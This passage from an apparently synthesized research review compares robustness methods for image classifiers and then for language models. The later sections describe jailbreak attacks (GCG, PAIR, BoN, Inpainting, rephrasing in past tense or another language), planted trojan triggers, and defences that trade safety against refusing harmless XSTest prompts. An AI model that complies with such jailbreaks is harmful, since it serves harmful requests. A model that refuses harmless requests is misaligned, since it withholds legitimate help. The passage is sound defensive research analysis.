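- Consistency shifts use neighbouring frames of a video that look alike to people. The score counts the worst answer a model gives within a group of frames.
- An adversarially filtered shift, ImageNet-A, contains only photographs that a particular ResNet-50 had misclassified.

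Several models had high effective robustness to artificial changes, but this was a poor predictor of their effective robustness to natural ones. Among models with robustness methods or extra data, effective robustness to ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks.

These correlations are low partly because there was little variation to predict. On ImageNetV2, the best of the highly accurate models scored only about two points above the line, and measurement error can easily hide a correlation across such a narrow range. The narrow range is the more important result, though, because it means that none of the 86 robustness methods had much effect on that shift. The models that did stand out had trained on much larger datasets, and even their gains were small and uneven.

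Robustness to some individual corruptions, such as brightness changes and Gaussian blur, predicted robustness to natural dataset shifts better than average robustness across corruptions did. Yet models trained on brightness changes or blur had no substantial effective robustness to those shifts. A corruption can therefore help rank models by natural robustness even if training on it provides little effective robustness.

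Adversarial training did best on the video tests, where adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one dataset and 4.9 on the other. This is plausible on the narrow view, because searching similar frames for the worst one resembles an attacker's search among slightly altered copies of an image. But the average relative robustness of the ResNet-50 versions was −8.5 and −0.7 points. Although they lost less accuracy than ordinary networks between the central frame and the worst frame, they started so much lower that they were still right less often on the worst frame.

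### Real blur and artistic renditions

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, reached a more favourable conclusion with different natural shifts. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr and built ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries, tattoos and other renditions of ImageNet objects. They also assembled photographs of shopfronts that varied by country, year and camera, and photographs of clothing that varied in size, viewpoint, zoom and how much of the garment was hidden.

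Their paper also introduced DeepAugment, which passes each training image through a network built to compress or sharpen images, while randomly altering that network's weights and internal signals. This distorts the image but leaves the object recognizable. The table gives percentage error rates on ImageNet-R and on the French shopfronts, the latter for networks trained on North American shopfronts.

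| Training | Ordinary photographs | ImageNet-R | Gain on ImageNet-R | French shopfronts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 baseline | 7.9 | 63.9 | – | 56.7 |
| Speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 | 1.8 | 57.4 |
| Style transfer | 8.9 | 58.5 | 5.4 | 59.3 |
| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 5.0 | 55.4 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 6.1 | 59.1 |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 | 10.7 | – |
| Adversarial training | 25.1 | 68.6 | −4.7 | – |
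| Ten times more labelled images | 7.0 | 62.8 | 1.1 | – |
| Larger network (ResNet-152) | 6.8 | 58.7 | 5.2 | – |

DeepAugment with AugMix cut the error on renditions by 10.7 points while the error on ordinary photographs barely changed, so better ordinary accuracy cannot explain the gain. A matched baseline would also need as many training steps as DeepAugment, which uses the original images and two distorted copies of each. Adding noise to the pixels helped much less than these more elaborate distortions. The adversarially trained network had the smallest gap in error between photographs and renditions, 43.5 points compared with the baseline's 56.0, but the highest error on both.

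Every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on the blurry photographs, and DeepAugment with AugMix again had the lowest error. The same kind of training had almost no effect on shopfronts. Error roughly doubled on French shopfronts whatever the method, and three of the four augmentations raised it slightly. For clothing, scores on shifted images rose mostly when ordinary scores did. AugMix, for example, raised the average shifted score from 55.1 to 57.3 and the ordinary score from 77.6 to 80.4.

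Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this pattern to texture. Ordinary networks rely heavily on texture to recognize objects, and augmentations that scramble it force them to use other cues. That helps when the shift changes texture, as in a painting or a blurred photograph. But a French bakery differs from a Mexican one in its architecture and design, which none of these augmentations alter.

### What the two studies dispute

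Hendrycks and colleagues presented their ImageNet-R results as clear evidence against the claim that robustness methods cannot help with natural shifts, which they attributed to an early version of the paper by Taori and colleagues. In the later version, Taori and colleagues tested models on ImageNet-R using their own measures and confirmed the gain. A model trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points. One adversarially trained network, which also had layers to remove noise from its features, had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7 points.

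The individual results conflict little, because the studies mostly tested different shifts. ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs with ordinary textures, so a method that reduces reliance on texture has little to correct there. The shopfront and clothing results come from the other paper, but they support Taori and colleagues.

Adversarial training is less consistent. It raised the error on ImageNet-R by 4.7 points in one study, but a different adversarially trained network lowered it by 5.7 points in the other. The networks differed in more than their training, so these figures don't show whether the attacks themselves help with renditions.

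Researchers still disagree about how well a high score on artificial corruptions predicts real-world robustness. Hendrycks and colleagues call ImageNet-C a systematic proxy for it, while Taori and colleagues find the benchmark's average score at most weakly predictive. The blurry photographs show that simulated blur is a good proxy for real blur, but blurs are four of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions, so this is weak evidence that the full set is a good proxy for real-world robustness.

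Part of the dispute comes from how robustness is measured. In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) measured it as the plain drop in accuracy and found a correlation above 0.85 between ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2, where Taori and colleagues had found 0.24. Their 21 models were also a different selection. The measure matters because two models on the same line relating ordinary accuracy to accuracy under shift can have different drops if their ordinary accuracies differ, and those differences can make drops on two tests rise and fall together.

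Laugros and colleagues also showed that the choice of corruptions affects how well a benchmark predicts performance on natural shifts. They sorted 40 corruptions into six categories, according to whether training on one protected against another. Scores on benchmarks that drew equally on all six categories had an average correlation of 0.75 with performance on five natural shifts, compared with 0.70 or less for two existing benchmarks. Benchmarks dominated by one or two categories were less predictive.

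### Tests since 2025

Newer studies have repeated the comparison with other tasks and larger models. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) covers semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The researchers compared the average scores of models trained on clear-weather images under the 15 standard corruptions with their average scores on real photographs of night, rain, snow and fog. The correlation was 0.759, and they conclude that artificial corruptions are generally a reliable proxy for real ones.

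That conclusion is compatible with the weak correlations of 2020, because Agnihotri and colleagues compared raw scores. A model that segments clear scenes better will probably segment both simulated and real snow better. The differences between corruption types are more informative, since overall quality should affect them all:

| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
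| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Simulated frost, which overlays a semi-transparent picture of ice, predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did. An engineer who picked training perturbations by name would therefore choose the wrong one for fog. Mintun and colleagues found the same weakness when they measured similarity between augmentations and corruptions. Even the high correlation for snow concerns only testing, so it does not establish that training on simulated snow would improve a model in real snow.

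In *CNS-Bench* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on an equal mix of ordinary photographs and synthetic images with gradual shifts. Its accuracy on a real shifted dataset improved, with no significant loss on ImageNet. They compared the fine-tuned network with the original, so some of the gain may come from the extra training itself.

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) used language models to test a related assumption, that a gain on one natural shift predicts a gain on another. They fine-tuned two families of models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and measured accuracy on the familiar dataset and seven others at many points during each training run. For each of the seven, they fitted a curve to predict accuracy from accuracy on the familiar dataset, then subtracted the prediction from the actual accuracy. The difference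 is effective robustness, tracked over time within one model. They then checked whether the differences for different datasets rose and fell together.

They found no general pattern. Two datasets could be positively correlated in one model and negatively correlated in another, and larger models were no more consistent. One model scored 86.0 percent on one unfamiliar dataset and 49.7 percent, about chance, on another. None of these models were trained with perturbations, but the results still limit what any single natural test can establish. Augmentation helped on Hendrycks and colleagues' renditions but not on their shopfronts, so testing on either one alone would have given a misleading picture of how broadly it helps.

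The best data on vision-language models, which connect images with text, concern adversarial training. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compares the original CLIP with versions that others had fine-tuned on attacked ImageNet images using the methods FARE and TeCoA. Wang, Xie and colleagues also trained a new model, ΔCLIP, on attacked images from the start. The table gives percentage accuracy on unattacked images.

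| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | Sketches | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 75.5 | 69.8 | 87.8 | 59.6 | 68.9 | 70.8 |
| FARE, weaker attack | 74.5 | 67.3 | 85.5 | 59.7 | 53.4 | 40.6 |
| FARE, stronger attack | 70.8 | 62.2 | 80.2 | 56.7 | 43.9 | 23.7 |
| TeCoA, weaker attack | 80.1 | 70.5 | 80.1 | 58.4 | 47.6 | 32.5 |
| TeCoA, stronger attack | 74.9 | 64.1 | 74.4 | 54.2 | 39.6 | 19.8 |
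| ΔCLIP | 74.8 | 66.7 | 91.3 | 68.3 | 63.3 | 46.1 |

The weaker version of FARE lost one point on ImageNet, 15.5 on ObjectNet and 30.2 on ImageNet-A. The attacks may not have caused all of these losses, because fine-tuning on ImageNet, even on clean images, can make CLIP lose some of what it learned from the web. The table doesn't include a version fine-tuned on clean ImageNet, which would show how much of the loss comes from fine-tuning alone.

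Comparing the two attack strengths avoids most of that problem, because the fine-tuning data stay the same. Fine-tuning against the stronger attack lowered FARE's accuracy by a further 3.7 points on ImageNet and 9.5 on ObjectNet, and TeCoA's by 5.2 and 8.0. On a logit scale, which straightens the lines much as the probit does, FARE's loss on ObjectNet is still about twice its loss on ImageNet, while TeCoA's two losses are nearly equal. So there is some evidence that fine-tuning against attacks does extra harm on ObjectNet, but only for FARE.

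ΔCLIP did much better than the fine-tuned models on ObjectNet and beat the original CLIP on renditions and sketches. But it is also a larger network, trained on a different set of a billion web images, partly with new captions. There is no matching network trained on the same data without attacks, so how much the attacks contributed is unknown.

There is less evidence for larger vision-language models that answer questions about images. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark of 14 corruptions on which accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated, so the linear trends reported in 2021 may not hold for these models. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) attributes their resistance to common corruptions to the many degraded images in their training data. If so, those corruptions are a poor held-out test, which is the same concern that led to LAION-C.

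### Backgrounds as misleading features

All the adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP lost a lot of accuracy on ObjectNet, and there is a theory of why adversarial training might cause this. A photograph contains core features, which belong to the object, and "spurious" features, such as the background, which correlate with the label in the training data but do not determine it. For example, cows usually stand on grass, but the correct label for a cow on a beach is still "cow".

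Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, analyse a linear model with weights $\theta$ that predicts a number $y$ from features $x$. For an attacker who may change the features by a total of $\epsilon$, measured in the norm $p$, the worst squared error is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\big(y - \theta^{\top}(x+\delta)\big)^2 = \big(|y-\theta^{\top}x| + \epsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1$$

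Adversarial training therefore favours weights with a small norm $\|\theta\|_q$. Suppose one core feature and one background feature each predict the label perfectly in training. The model can put all its weight on the core feature, (1, 0), or split it equally between the two, (0.5, 0.5).

| What the attack limits | What training penalizes | Penalty for (1, 0) | Penalty for (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
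| sum of all changes ($p=1$) | largest weight | 1 | 0.5 |
| overall distance ($p=2$) | root of summed squares | 1 | 0.71 |
| each change separately ($p=\infty$) | sum of weights | 1 | 1 |

Under the first two limits, using the background makes the model harder to attack, because the attacker has to divide a fixed budget between two features. Spreading weight in the same way halved the error from one faulty thermometer, but it helped there because both readings were genuine. If the background reverses, so that it is −1 when the core feature is 1, the model with equal weights outputs 0, while the model that uses only the core feature still outputs 1.

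Under the third limit, the attacker can change every feature by the full $\epsilon$ at once, so spreading weight across features brings no advantage. The exception is a background feature with larger values. If its values are three times as large, a weight of 1/3 contributes the same amount to the output, and the penalty for relying on that feature alone drops to 1/3.

Moayeri and colleagues compared 20 adversarially trained ResNets with ordinary ones. Half were trained against attacks that limited the total change to an image, and half against attacks that limited the change to each pixel. The corruptions in ImageNet-C damage both object and background but keep them together, so a model can still rely on backgrounds. ObjectNet separates objects from their usual backgrounds. The ratio of ImageNet-C accuracy to ordinary accuracy was about the same for all the networks, but the corresponding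 ratio for ObjectNet was lower for the adversarially trained ones.

A ratio only roughly controls for differences in accuracy. On a shift as hard as ObjectNet, less accurate models may keep a smaller fraction of their accuracy anyway, so a fairer comparison would be with ordinary networks of the same accuracy. ObjectNet changes the angle and rotation of objects as well as the background.

A more direct test is to paste objects onto new backgrounds. Moayeri and colleagues measured how much accuracy fell when the new background came from a random class instead of the object's own. Accuracy fell more than in ordinary networks for nine of the ten networks trained on overall-distance attacks, but for only five of the ten trained on per-pixel attacks. For one ResNet-50 with the strongest overall-distance training, accuracy fell by 18.9 percent of its starting value, compared with 9.7 percent for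 the ordinary version. In a similar test with land and water birds, the fall was larger than in ordinary networks for all ten networks trained on overall-distance attacks and six of the ten trained on per-pixel attacks. The theory predicts this difference between the two kinds of attack, which would be hard to explain by low accuracy alone.

Misleading features also limit other kinds of perturbation training. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that augmentation sometimes beat large pretrained models, but only in settings without a misleading correlation. Models did worse under such a correlation than under several other shifts combined.

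### When attacks reduce reliance on the background

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, find conditions in which per-feature attacks have the opposite effect. They train a classifier on clean data, use it to generate attacks, and train a second classifier on the attacked data. The second classifier relies less on the misleading feature if that feature agrees with the label only moderately often. If the feature almost always agrees with the label, the second classifier still relies less on it when the core feature separates the classes more easily.

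Their simplest case has two features, each with independent noise of variance 1. The core feature has mean $y\mu_1$. The misleading feature has mean $y\mu_2$ in a majority of examples, a share $\zeta$, and $-y\mu_2$ in the rest. If $r$ is the weight on the misleading feature divided by the weight on the core feature, accuracy on the minority, where the misleading feature points the wrong way, is

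$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1 - r\mu_2}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}\right)$$

The attack moves both features by $\epsilon$ toward the wrong answer. With $\mu_1=2$, $\mu_2=1$, $\zeta=0.95$ and $\epsilon=0.2$, the core feature's average pull toward the correct answer falls from 2 to 1.8, a loss of 10 percent. The misleading feature's average pull falls from $0.95-0.05=0.9$ to 0.7, a loss of 22 percent. The same $\epsilon$ removes a larger share of the weaker feature's pull, so the second classifier gives that feature less weight.

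The table gives the solution for this case and two others, all with $\epsilon=0.2$. In each case, $r$ is the ratio that maximizes accuracy on the training data. The reported accuracy is the percentage of unattacked minority examples classified correctly.

| $\mu_1$ (core) | $\mu_2$ (misleading) | $\zeta$ | $r$, clean training | $r$, attacked training | Minority accuracy, clean | Minority accuracy, attacked |
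|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 94.1 | 94.7 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.73 | 28.0 | 10.9 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.173 | 0.171 | 74.0 | 74.2 |

In the second row, the misleading feature has a stronger average pull than the core feature, 1.8 against 1. The attack now takes the larger share from the core feature, the weight on the misleading feature nearly doubles, and minority accuracy falls sharply. The third row has the same features, but they agree in only 70 percent of examples. This lowers the misleading feature's average pull to 0.8, below the core feature's, and the harm disappears. The benefits in the first and third rows are tiny compared with the damage in the second.

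Attacks with limited overall distance behave differently because they change each feature in proportion to its weight. They therefore weaken the first classifier's main feature most, which pushes the second classifier toward the other one. If the first classifier relied mainly on the core feature, the second will rely more on the misleading one, which matches the 2022 results.

Wang, Pan and Wang tested their predictions only on synthetic data with linear classifiers, where standard adversarial training gave similar results to their two-stage version. They note that it is hard to measure how separable a feature is in real images. An engineer therefore cannot easily tell in advance whether a dataset resembles the first row or the second. The 2022 experiments are consistent with both, since per-pixel attacks increased reliance on pasted backgrounds in only about half of the networks.

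## Whether adversarial training protects against unseen attacks

The guarantee of adversarial training covers only the perturbations its developers chose, but a real attacker can use others. Researchers have tested whether the protection extends to unseen kinds of attack, first with image classifiers and later with language models. An attack on a language model, often called a jailbreak, is a prompt that gets the model to comply with a harmful request.

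### Unforeseen attacks on image classifiers

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) adversarially trained 48 networks. Most of their main results come from a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Their benchmark is meant for networks trained under the usual limits on how much each pixel can change or on the image's overall distance from the original. It reserves six other attacks for testing: one that limits the sum of all pixel changes, elastic warping, changes to the image's JPEG encoding, and worst-case versions of fog, snow and a striped texture called Gabor noise.

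A network can resist a weak version of an attack and fail against a stronger one, so the benchmark uses six sizes of each. For a network $M$ and an attack $A$ with sizes $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_6$, the score is

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

The numerator is the sum of the network's accuracies under attack. The denominator is the sum of the best accuracies that Kang and colleagues could reach by training directly against $A$. For Gabor noise, these best accuracies average 61.5 percent, so a network that averages about 31 percent scores 50. The table gives the mean score over the six unseen attacks. Attack sizes are comparable only between attacks with the same kind of limit.

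| Training | Attack size | Clean accuracy | Score on trained attack | Mean score, unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 86.7 | – | 14.0 |
| Per-pixel limit | 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| Per-pixel limit | 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Per-pixel limit | 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| Per-pixel limit | 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| Overall-distance limit | 600 | 84.7 | 71.6 | 40.0 |
| Overall-distance limit | 2,400 | 76.8 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
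| Both limits | 16 and 4,800 | 68.4 | 81.5 and 87.9 | 50.9 |

The scores reported by Kang and colleagues support a milder conclusion than the one they draw, which is that existing defences give little robustness to unforeseen attacks. Training with the overall-distance limit raised the mean score from 14.0 to 50.7 and helped substantially against every unseen attack except fog. However, this protection was only about half of what direct training achieves, and clean accuracy fell by 9.9 points. Weaker training, at size 600, gave a better trade-off, with a gain of 26 points on unseen attacks and a loss of only 2 on clean images.

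Beyond a certain strength, per-pixel training improved protection against its own attack but weakened protection against others. As the attack size increased from 4 to 16, the score on the trained attack rose from 72.1 to 89.1, while the score on unseen attacks fell from 42.3 to 37.5. A developer who tested only on the trained attack would therefore have picked a network that did worse on unseen ones. Training against both kinds of attack took twice the computation and added only 0.2 points to the best result from training against one kind.

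The ordinary network also used much less computation than the adversarially trained ones, so it is not a matched baseline. But more training alone probably does not explain the gap. A larger network that trained on about a billion images scored only 19.0, compared with 13.4 for the same design without those images. AugMix, which involves no attacks, raised another network's score from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its clean accuracy.

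### New images or new attacks

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, found more consistent transfer between datasets. They keep a public ranking of robust image classifiers and test the adversarially trained ones with a standard set of four attacks. Networks that were more accurate under attack on CIFAR-10 also tended to be more accurate under attack on variants of it, such as a newly collected version and one with images from another source.

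This test changed the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$ in the min-max objective but kept the attacker's allowed set $\mathcal{S}$ the same as in training. Kang and colleagues kept $\mathcal{D}$ and changed $\mathcal{S}$. A network could do well on every variant of CIFAR-10 and still fail against any attack outside $\mathcal{S}$, so the correlation is not evidence of protection against unseen kinds of attack.

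Croce and colleagues also show that a weak test can exaggerate robustness. The developers of one defence had reported 52.4 percent accuracy under attack. The standard attacks lowered this to 18.5 percent, and a more persistent version of one of them lowered it to 7.4 percent. Accuracy under any particular attack is only an upper limit on a model's robustness, and this is also true for language models.

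### Perturbing a model's internal activations

Developers cannot list every attack in advance. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tried to avoid the need for a list by perturbing a model's internal activations instead of its inputs. Write the model as two parts, where $f_{\theta_1}$ turns an input into activations and $g_{\theta_2}$ turns the activations into an answer. The objective is

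$$\min_{\theta_1,\theta_2}\;\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_p\le\epsilon} L\big(g_{\theta_2}(f_{\theta_1}(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The only difference from ordinary adversarial training is where $\delta_i$ enters. The idea is that very different inputs may cause a failure through similar activations. If so, training on disturbed activations could prevent the failure even when nobody knows an input that causes it. The method can also produce activations that no real input would cause, so some of the training may be wasted.

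In the image experiment, Casper and colleagues planted eight trojans (hidden triggers that make a model give a wrong answer) in a ResNet-50. They then fine-tuned the network on clean images with attacks on the inputs, attacks on the activations, or random noise in the activations. This fine-tuning included neither the triggers nor the 18 test attacks, which came from a larger version of Kang and colleagues' benchmark.

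All the best trade-offs between clean accuracy and robustness came from latent adversarial training. On the 18 attacks, the area under the trade-off curve grew 68 percent more with latent training than with training against attacks on the inputs. The advantage was also 68 percent for trojans triggered by a pasted patch, but only 1.5 percent for those triggered by a natural feature of the image.

Most networks that Casper and colleagues fine-tuned on input attacks became less robust to the 18 unseen attacks, whereas Kang and colleagues found gains in 2019. The results may differ because Kang and colleagues trained for 90 epochs (passes through the data) and Casper and colleagues fine-tuned for one.

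Results on text were weaker. Latent training had an advantage of about 1 percent for a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries. In the language model Llama-2-7B-chat, it removed trojans better than training with input attacks on one dataset and worse on another. With some settings, all three methods made a trojan harder to remove.

These comparisons show that latent training often beats ordinary adversarial training, both on clean data and under attack. They do not measure a transfer gain, because every method involved perturbations. The results depended heavily on the choice of layer, which the team selected by comparing clean and robust performance across layers. If that comparison used the test attacks, those attacks were not fully held out.

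### Too narrow a range of requests

A language model can get a perfect safety score by refusing everything. Researchers therefore report the attack success rate together with compliance on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. A defence that lowers both may only have made the model refuse more often.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, note that adversarially trained models can resist elaborate optimized attacks yet comply when someone puts the same request in the past tense or in another language. They attribute this to two separate sources of error: failing to find the worst perturbation near each training prompt, which most research tries to fix, and using training prompts that cover too little of the range of ordinary language.

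Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), addresses both. It uses a generative model to produce many differently worded requests for each harmful behaviour in the training set, then perturbs the requests' embeddings, the numbers that represent each word inside the model being trained. Continuous adversarial training (CAT), the main baseline, applies the same kind of perturbation to a fixed set of prompts.

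A theorem supports the approach. Suppose the absolute value of the loss never exceeds $M$, and the average total variation distance between the generator's requests and real ones is at most $\eta$, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then the average loss on generated requests is within $2M\eta$ of the average loss on real ones. This bound is useful only if $\eta$ is small, which Hu and colleagues assume.

The table gives attack success rates in percent on 100 harmful behaviours that were not used in training. GCG, PAIR, BoN and Inpainting are published automated attacks. Direct means the plain request, repeated many times. The last two columns give compliance on XSTest and accuracy on MMLU exam questions.

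| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | BoN | Direct | Inpainting | Any | XSTest | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, original | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 | 63.8 |
| Llama 8B, CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 | 63.7 |
| Llama 8B, generated prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 | 64.4 |
| Llama 8B, DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 | 63.9 |
| Qwen 14B, original | 92 | 45 | 98 | 27 | 99 | 100 | 74.8 | 78.9 |
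| Qwen 14B, CAT | 9 | 14 | 11 | 0 | 92 | 93 | 54.4 | 78.7 |
| Qwen 14B, DAT | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 18 | 46.4 | 77.3 |

DAT's largest advantage is on Inpainting, but its training prompts come from the same process as that attack. The test therefore used new harmful requests with a familiar kind of attack, as with the CIFAR-10 variants. On the other four attacks, which DAT did not train on, Llama did no better with DAT (an average attack success rate of 4.5 percent) than with CAT (4.25 percent). Qwen did better with DAT, at 2 percent compared with 8.5 percent with CAT.

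The version of DAT with generated prompts but no embedding perturbations cut Inpainting's success rate from 98 to 23 percent but left BoN's at 88 percent. CAT cut BoN's to zero but left Inpainting's at 88 percent. Each component protected mainly against one of these two attacks, and DAT did well overall because it combined them, which fits the narrow view. Still, CAT greatly reduced the success of GCG and BoN without training on attack text, so the protection from perturbing embeddings does transfer to some text attacks.

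General knowledge barely changed on Llama and fell by 1.6 points on Qwen, but compliance with harmless XSTest prompts dropped by about 20 points on Llama and 28 on Qwen. Part of the improvement over the original models may therefore be indiscriminate refusal. Such refusal can't easily explain DAT's advantage over CAT on Llama, where both complied with harmless prompts equally often. When Hu and colleagues increased the number of generated prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16, Inpainting's success fell from 54 to 22 percent while XSTest compliance stayed near 40 percent. The wider range of prompts therefore did more against this familiar attack than increase indiscriminate refusal.

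The scores on unseen attacks may be too favourable. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, retested the released DAT models and obtained similar results except on PAIR, one of the attacks not used in DAT's training. Their implementation of PAIR succeeded on 38 percent of behaviours with Llama and 35 percent with Qwen, while Hu and colleagues had reported 8 and 0 percent.

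### Giving hard examples more weight

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, keep the existing attacks and change how much each training example counts. Standard methods average the loss over all examples, so a few severe failures can disappear among many easy successes. Their method, WARDEN, instead minimizes the worst average over all reweightings that stay close to the original data. The central term is

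$$\tau\,\log\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{L/\tau}\big]$$

where $L$ is the loss on an attacked example and $\tau$ controls how strongly the hard examples dominate. Take four examples with losses of 1, 1, 1 and 3. Under an ordinary average each has a weight of 25 percent. With $\tau=10$ the hard one gets about 29 percent, and with $\tau=1$ about 71 percent. WARDEN adjusts $\tau$ during training, either by learning it gradually or by solving for the best value at each step.

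The test used 40 harmful behaviours and four kinds of prompt: plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, and the automated attacks AutoDAN and GCG. The table covers versions of WARDEN built on CAT and on CAPO, a related method. Both methods train on perturbed embeddings, so training did not include the jailbreaks or the automated attacks. Each cell shows the result before and after adding WARDEN, in percent.

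| Model and base method | Setting of $\tau$ | Average attack success | Harmless queries | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, CAPO | solved | 44.1 → 20.6 | 97.5 → 95 | 51.5 → 52.4 |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | learned | 10.0 → 5.6 | 100 → 95 | 53.6 → 53.7 |
| Zephyr 7B, CAPO | solved | 22.6 → 12.1 | 97.5 → 47.5 | 58.2 → 56.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, CAT | learned | 6.3 → 0 | 100 → 65 | 64.2 → 63.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, CAT | solved | 6.3 → 4.5 | 100 → 100 | 64.2 → 64.0 |

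The first row is the best evidence for WARDEN. On the three unseen attacks alone, the average success rate fell from about 36 to 17 percent, with little change on harmless queries or exam questions. In the third and fourth rows, over-refusal could account for much of the gain. The Zephyr model failed on more than half of the harmless queries, which the MMLU scores barely reflect. Those queries were 40 simple ones, an easier test than XSTest, so a model could score 100 percent and still refuse too many prompts that only look dangerous.

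The last row's gain of about 1.8 points is too small to mean much, because two versions of CAT for the same model differed by 5 points. The released version had an average attack success rate of 1.25 percent, and the team's own rerun had 6.25 percent. WARDEN reweights examples already in the training data but adds no new kinds, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that emphasizing the hard ones does not guarantee robustness to substantially different attacks.

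### Recovering from an unsafe start

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If training only teaches it to open with a standard refusal, it may be unable to correct an answer that begins unsafely. Akhondzadeh and colleagues therefore distinguish a safe start from recovery, which means returning to a refusal after an unsafe start.

The defence trains the model on its own answers. A "student" copy responds to the attacked version of a request, while a frozen "teacher" copy is given the original, which it normally refuses. At each token of the student's answer, training moves its next-token probabilities toward the teacher's, so the student is corrected in the middle of bad answers. A similar comparison on harmless prompts discourages the student from refusing everything.

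For an unfinished answer $w$, let $r_S(w)$ be the probability that the student under attack eventually refuses, and $r_T(w)$ the same probability for the teacher. If $K(w)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their possible continuations, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ, then

$$|r_S(w)-r_T(w)|\le\sqrt{K(w)/2}$$

The two probabilities differ by at most 0.1 when $K(w)=0.02$, but when $K(w)=2$ the limit is 1, which any two probabilities satisfy. The guarantee also depends on the teacher, since a student that closely copies a teacher that rarely recovers will rarely recover either.

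The next table gives results from a single set of tests. Akhondzadeh and colleagues also retested a released model from later work on latent adversarial training.

| Model and defence | PAIR success | Any attack | XSTest compliance | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B, original | 92 | 100 | 84.0 | 78.9 |
| Qwen 14B, DAT | 35 | 44 | 50.0 | 77.3 |
| Qwen 14B, self-distillation | 3 | 14 | 31.2 | 78.2 |
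| Llama 8B, original | 70 | 100 | 80.0 | 63.8 |
| Llama 8B, latent training | 56 | 96 | 52.8 | 61.9 |
| Llama 8B, DAT | 38 | 47 | 42.4 | 63.1 |
| Llama 8B, self-distillation | 0 | 8 | 44.0 | 63.3 |

Self-distillation has the lowest attack success, but its training included GCG, PAIR, BoN, Inpainting and AutoDAN. Only the harmful requests in the test were new, except that Qwen was also tested on repeating the plain request, which was not in its training. DAT had not trained on PAIR, which accounts for much of the difference between the two methods. The comparison therefore shows the effect of training on the tested attacks and cannot measure transfer to unseen ones.

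On Qwen, over-refusal is also a serious alternative explanation. The defended model complied with only 31 percent of harmless prompts. It refused 68 percent of harmless prompts that use a word such as "kill" innocently, up from 8 percent before the defense. On Llama, the self-distilled model complied with harmless prompts slightly more often than the DAT model, so extra refusal does not explain its lower attack success.

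The recovery test comes closer to a held-out condition. The researchers started each model's answer with the first few tokens of a harmful one. They had not done this in training, although the student's own answers sometimes began in a similar way. On Qwen, the self-distilled model refused or changed to a harmless direction more often than the DAT model at every length tested. However, the DAT model seldom complied and mostly produced broken or repetitive text. On Llama, self-distillation did not improve safety over DAT. After eight tokens, both models complied 9 percent of the time, and the DAT model refused explicitly more often.

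The row for latent training covers jailbreaks, which Casper and colleagues did not test. Training on disturbed activations cut the success rate of BoN from 100 percent to zero and that of GCG from 59 percent to 11 percent. But PAIR still succeeded on 56 percent of behaviours and Inpainting on 92 percent. This training does not require a list of attacks, but it protected unevenly against the attacks tested.

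### Whether the training attacks need variety

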